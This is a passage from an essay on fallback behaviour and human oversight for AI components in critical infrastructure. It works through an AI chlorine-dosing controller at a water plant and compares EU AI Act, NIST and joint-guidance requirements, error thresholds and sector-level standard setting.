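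Harmonised standards are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into technical requirements. Once the EU publishes a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (July 2026) described the postponement as giving the standards committee time to publish the standards. Delays in the standards were one reason for the new dates, but Legal 500 points out that the dates are fixed even if the standards aren't ready. If a standard on robustness is late, providers will have to show by other means that their systems are resilient enough.

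### A chlorine controller as a test case

Suppose a water company uses an AI component to set the speed of the pump that adds chlorine to drinking water. The plant treats 500 cubic metres an hour and adds 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre (mg/L). Impurities use up 1 mg/L, leaving 1 mg/L in the water. The company must keep this remainder between 0.5 and 3 mg/L. A reservoir after the plant can supply the town for six hours.

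One morning the AI component becomes uncertain. The company has several possible defaults:

- Stopping the chlorine pump would send undisinfected water to the reservoir.
- Holding the pump's speed works while the flow is constant. If the flow drops to 200 cubic metres an hour, the same amount of chlorine gives a dose of 5 mg/L and leaves 4 mg/L, which is too much.
- A simple controller that adds 2 mg/L whatever the flow avoids this problem. But if a storm washes in more impurities that use up 1.8 mg/L, only 0.2 mg/L remains, which is too little.
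- The same controller set to 2.5 mg/L leaves 1.5 mg/L on a normal day and 0.7 mg/L after the storm. Both are within the limits.
- Closing the plant's outlet and stopping treatment protects the town for up to six hours, if the reservoir is full and the water already in it is safe.

A good specification would use the fixed 2.5 mg/L dose first, and close the outlet if a separate chlorine sensor shows that the dose isn't working. The official texts would help the company only part of the way there:

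| Question | Joint guidance | NIST concept note | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it binding? | No | No | Yes, from December 2027, if the controller is high-risk |
| Does the plant need a fallback? | Yes, conventional or manual | The profile will address fail-safe operation | A backup is one way to show resilience |
| When should it switch? | At thresholds the company sets | Not stated | Not stated, but the provider must set thresholds for tests |
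| What should the pump do then? | Avoid disrupting critical operations | Not stated | Not stated, but the AI must halt in a safe state |
| Must a person approve each dose? | No, but the company should limit AI control without a person | No, but its example system alerts supervisors | No, but people must be able to override and stop the AI |

The Act probably covers this controller, because a wrong dose could make people ill. The recital makes this less certain, because disinfection is part of the plant's normal work. The Act would much more clearly cover a separate AI system that only monitored the chlorine level and closed the outlet if the dose was wrong. But it would be odd for the Act to cover that system and not the controller that sets the dose.

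A stop button that cut power to both the AI component and the chlorine pump would be dangerous. A regulator could reasonably argue that it violates Article 14, because the resulting state isn't safe. But the article doesn't specify the figure of 2.5 mg/L, which comes from the company's water-quality limits and its records of past storms.

Human oversight is easier here than on a power grid. The company could let the AI component make changes of up to 0.5 mg/L by itself and require approval for larger ones. While the AI component waits for an answer, the pump should follow the fixed dose, so that the water is still treated if the operator is busy elsewhere.

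### Who should choose the thresholds?

The consequences of acting and of falling back vary too much for one error threshold to suit every sector. Under the earlier formula, a controller should act only if its error probability is below (*G* + *F*)/(*G* + *L*). Suppose a correct chlorine setting brings a gain (*G*) of 10 and a wrong one a loss (*L*) of 50,000. If the plant can fall back on a fixed dose with no loss (*F* = 0), the threshold is about 0.02%. If the only fallback is to close the outlet while the reservoir is low, with a loss of 5,000, the threshold is about 10%, or 500 times higher. The AI component and the water are the same in both cases, so even a single threshold for all water plants would be wrong for many of them.

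Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI struggles in cascading failures and crises beyond its training assumptions if it was built for uncertainty it can represent statistically. They propose limits on autonomy and four modes of oversight, both matched to infrastructure sectors by task complexity, level of risk and severity of consequences.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU's AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mostly postponed the problem. Her criticism covers high-risk AI in general and is less convincing for fallbacks in infrastructure. Articles 14 and 15 are too vague, but they require little that a careful engineer wouldn't do anyway. The paperwork could still be a heavy burden for a small supplier, particularly while the standards are missing.

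Engineers have a more practical reason to object to the current texts, which is that the advice to set a threshold is hard to follow. An owner needs failure data, a model of the plant and hundreds of tests to do it. Cybersecurity Dive reports that many infrastructure operators, especially in the water sector, have very small security budgets and no dedicated security staff. Such a company is unlikely to have someone who can calibrate an ensemble of neural networks. It may copy the supplier's default instead, and if hundreds of others do the same, the shared setting becomes another common cause of failure.

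Leaving thresholds to individual owners also fails when other people bear the consequences. This happens when data centres disconnect from the grid, so grid regulators have to set the threshold for disconnecting.

Sector bodies are best placed to do most of this work. A water association could publish tested fallback settings for common types of plant, a method for adjusting them to local conditions, and the number of trials needed to support a change. The owner would still have to measure flow, reservoir capacity and staff travel time, but would not have to invent a method. General AI rules could require every owner to record the trigger, the fallback, the time limit and the test results, without setting the values.

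In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that owners should add such protections now, because problems will become harder and more expensive to correct as infrastructure comes to depend on AI. They also expect AI gradually to replace human labour, which would leave people fewer chances to intervene. For a water company, the cheapest time to fit a fixed-dose controller and a separate chlorine sensor is before the AI component goes live, while the people who used to set the dose by hand still work there.
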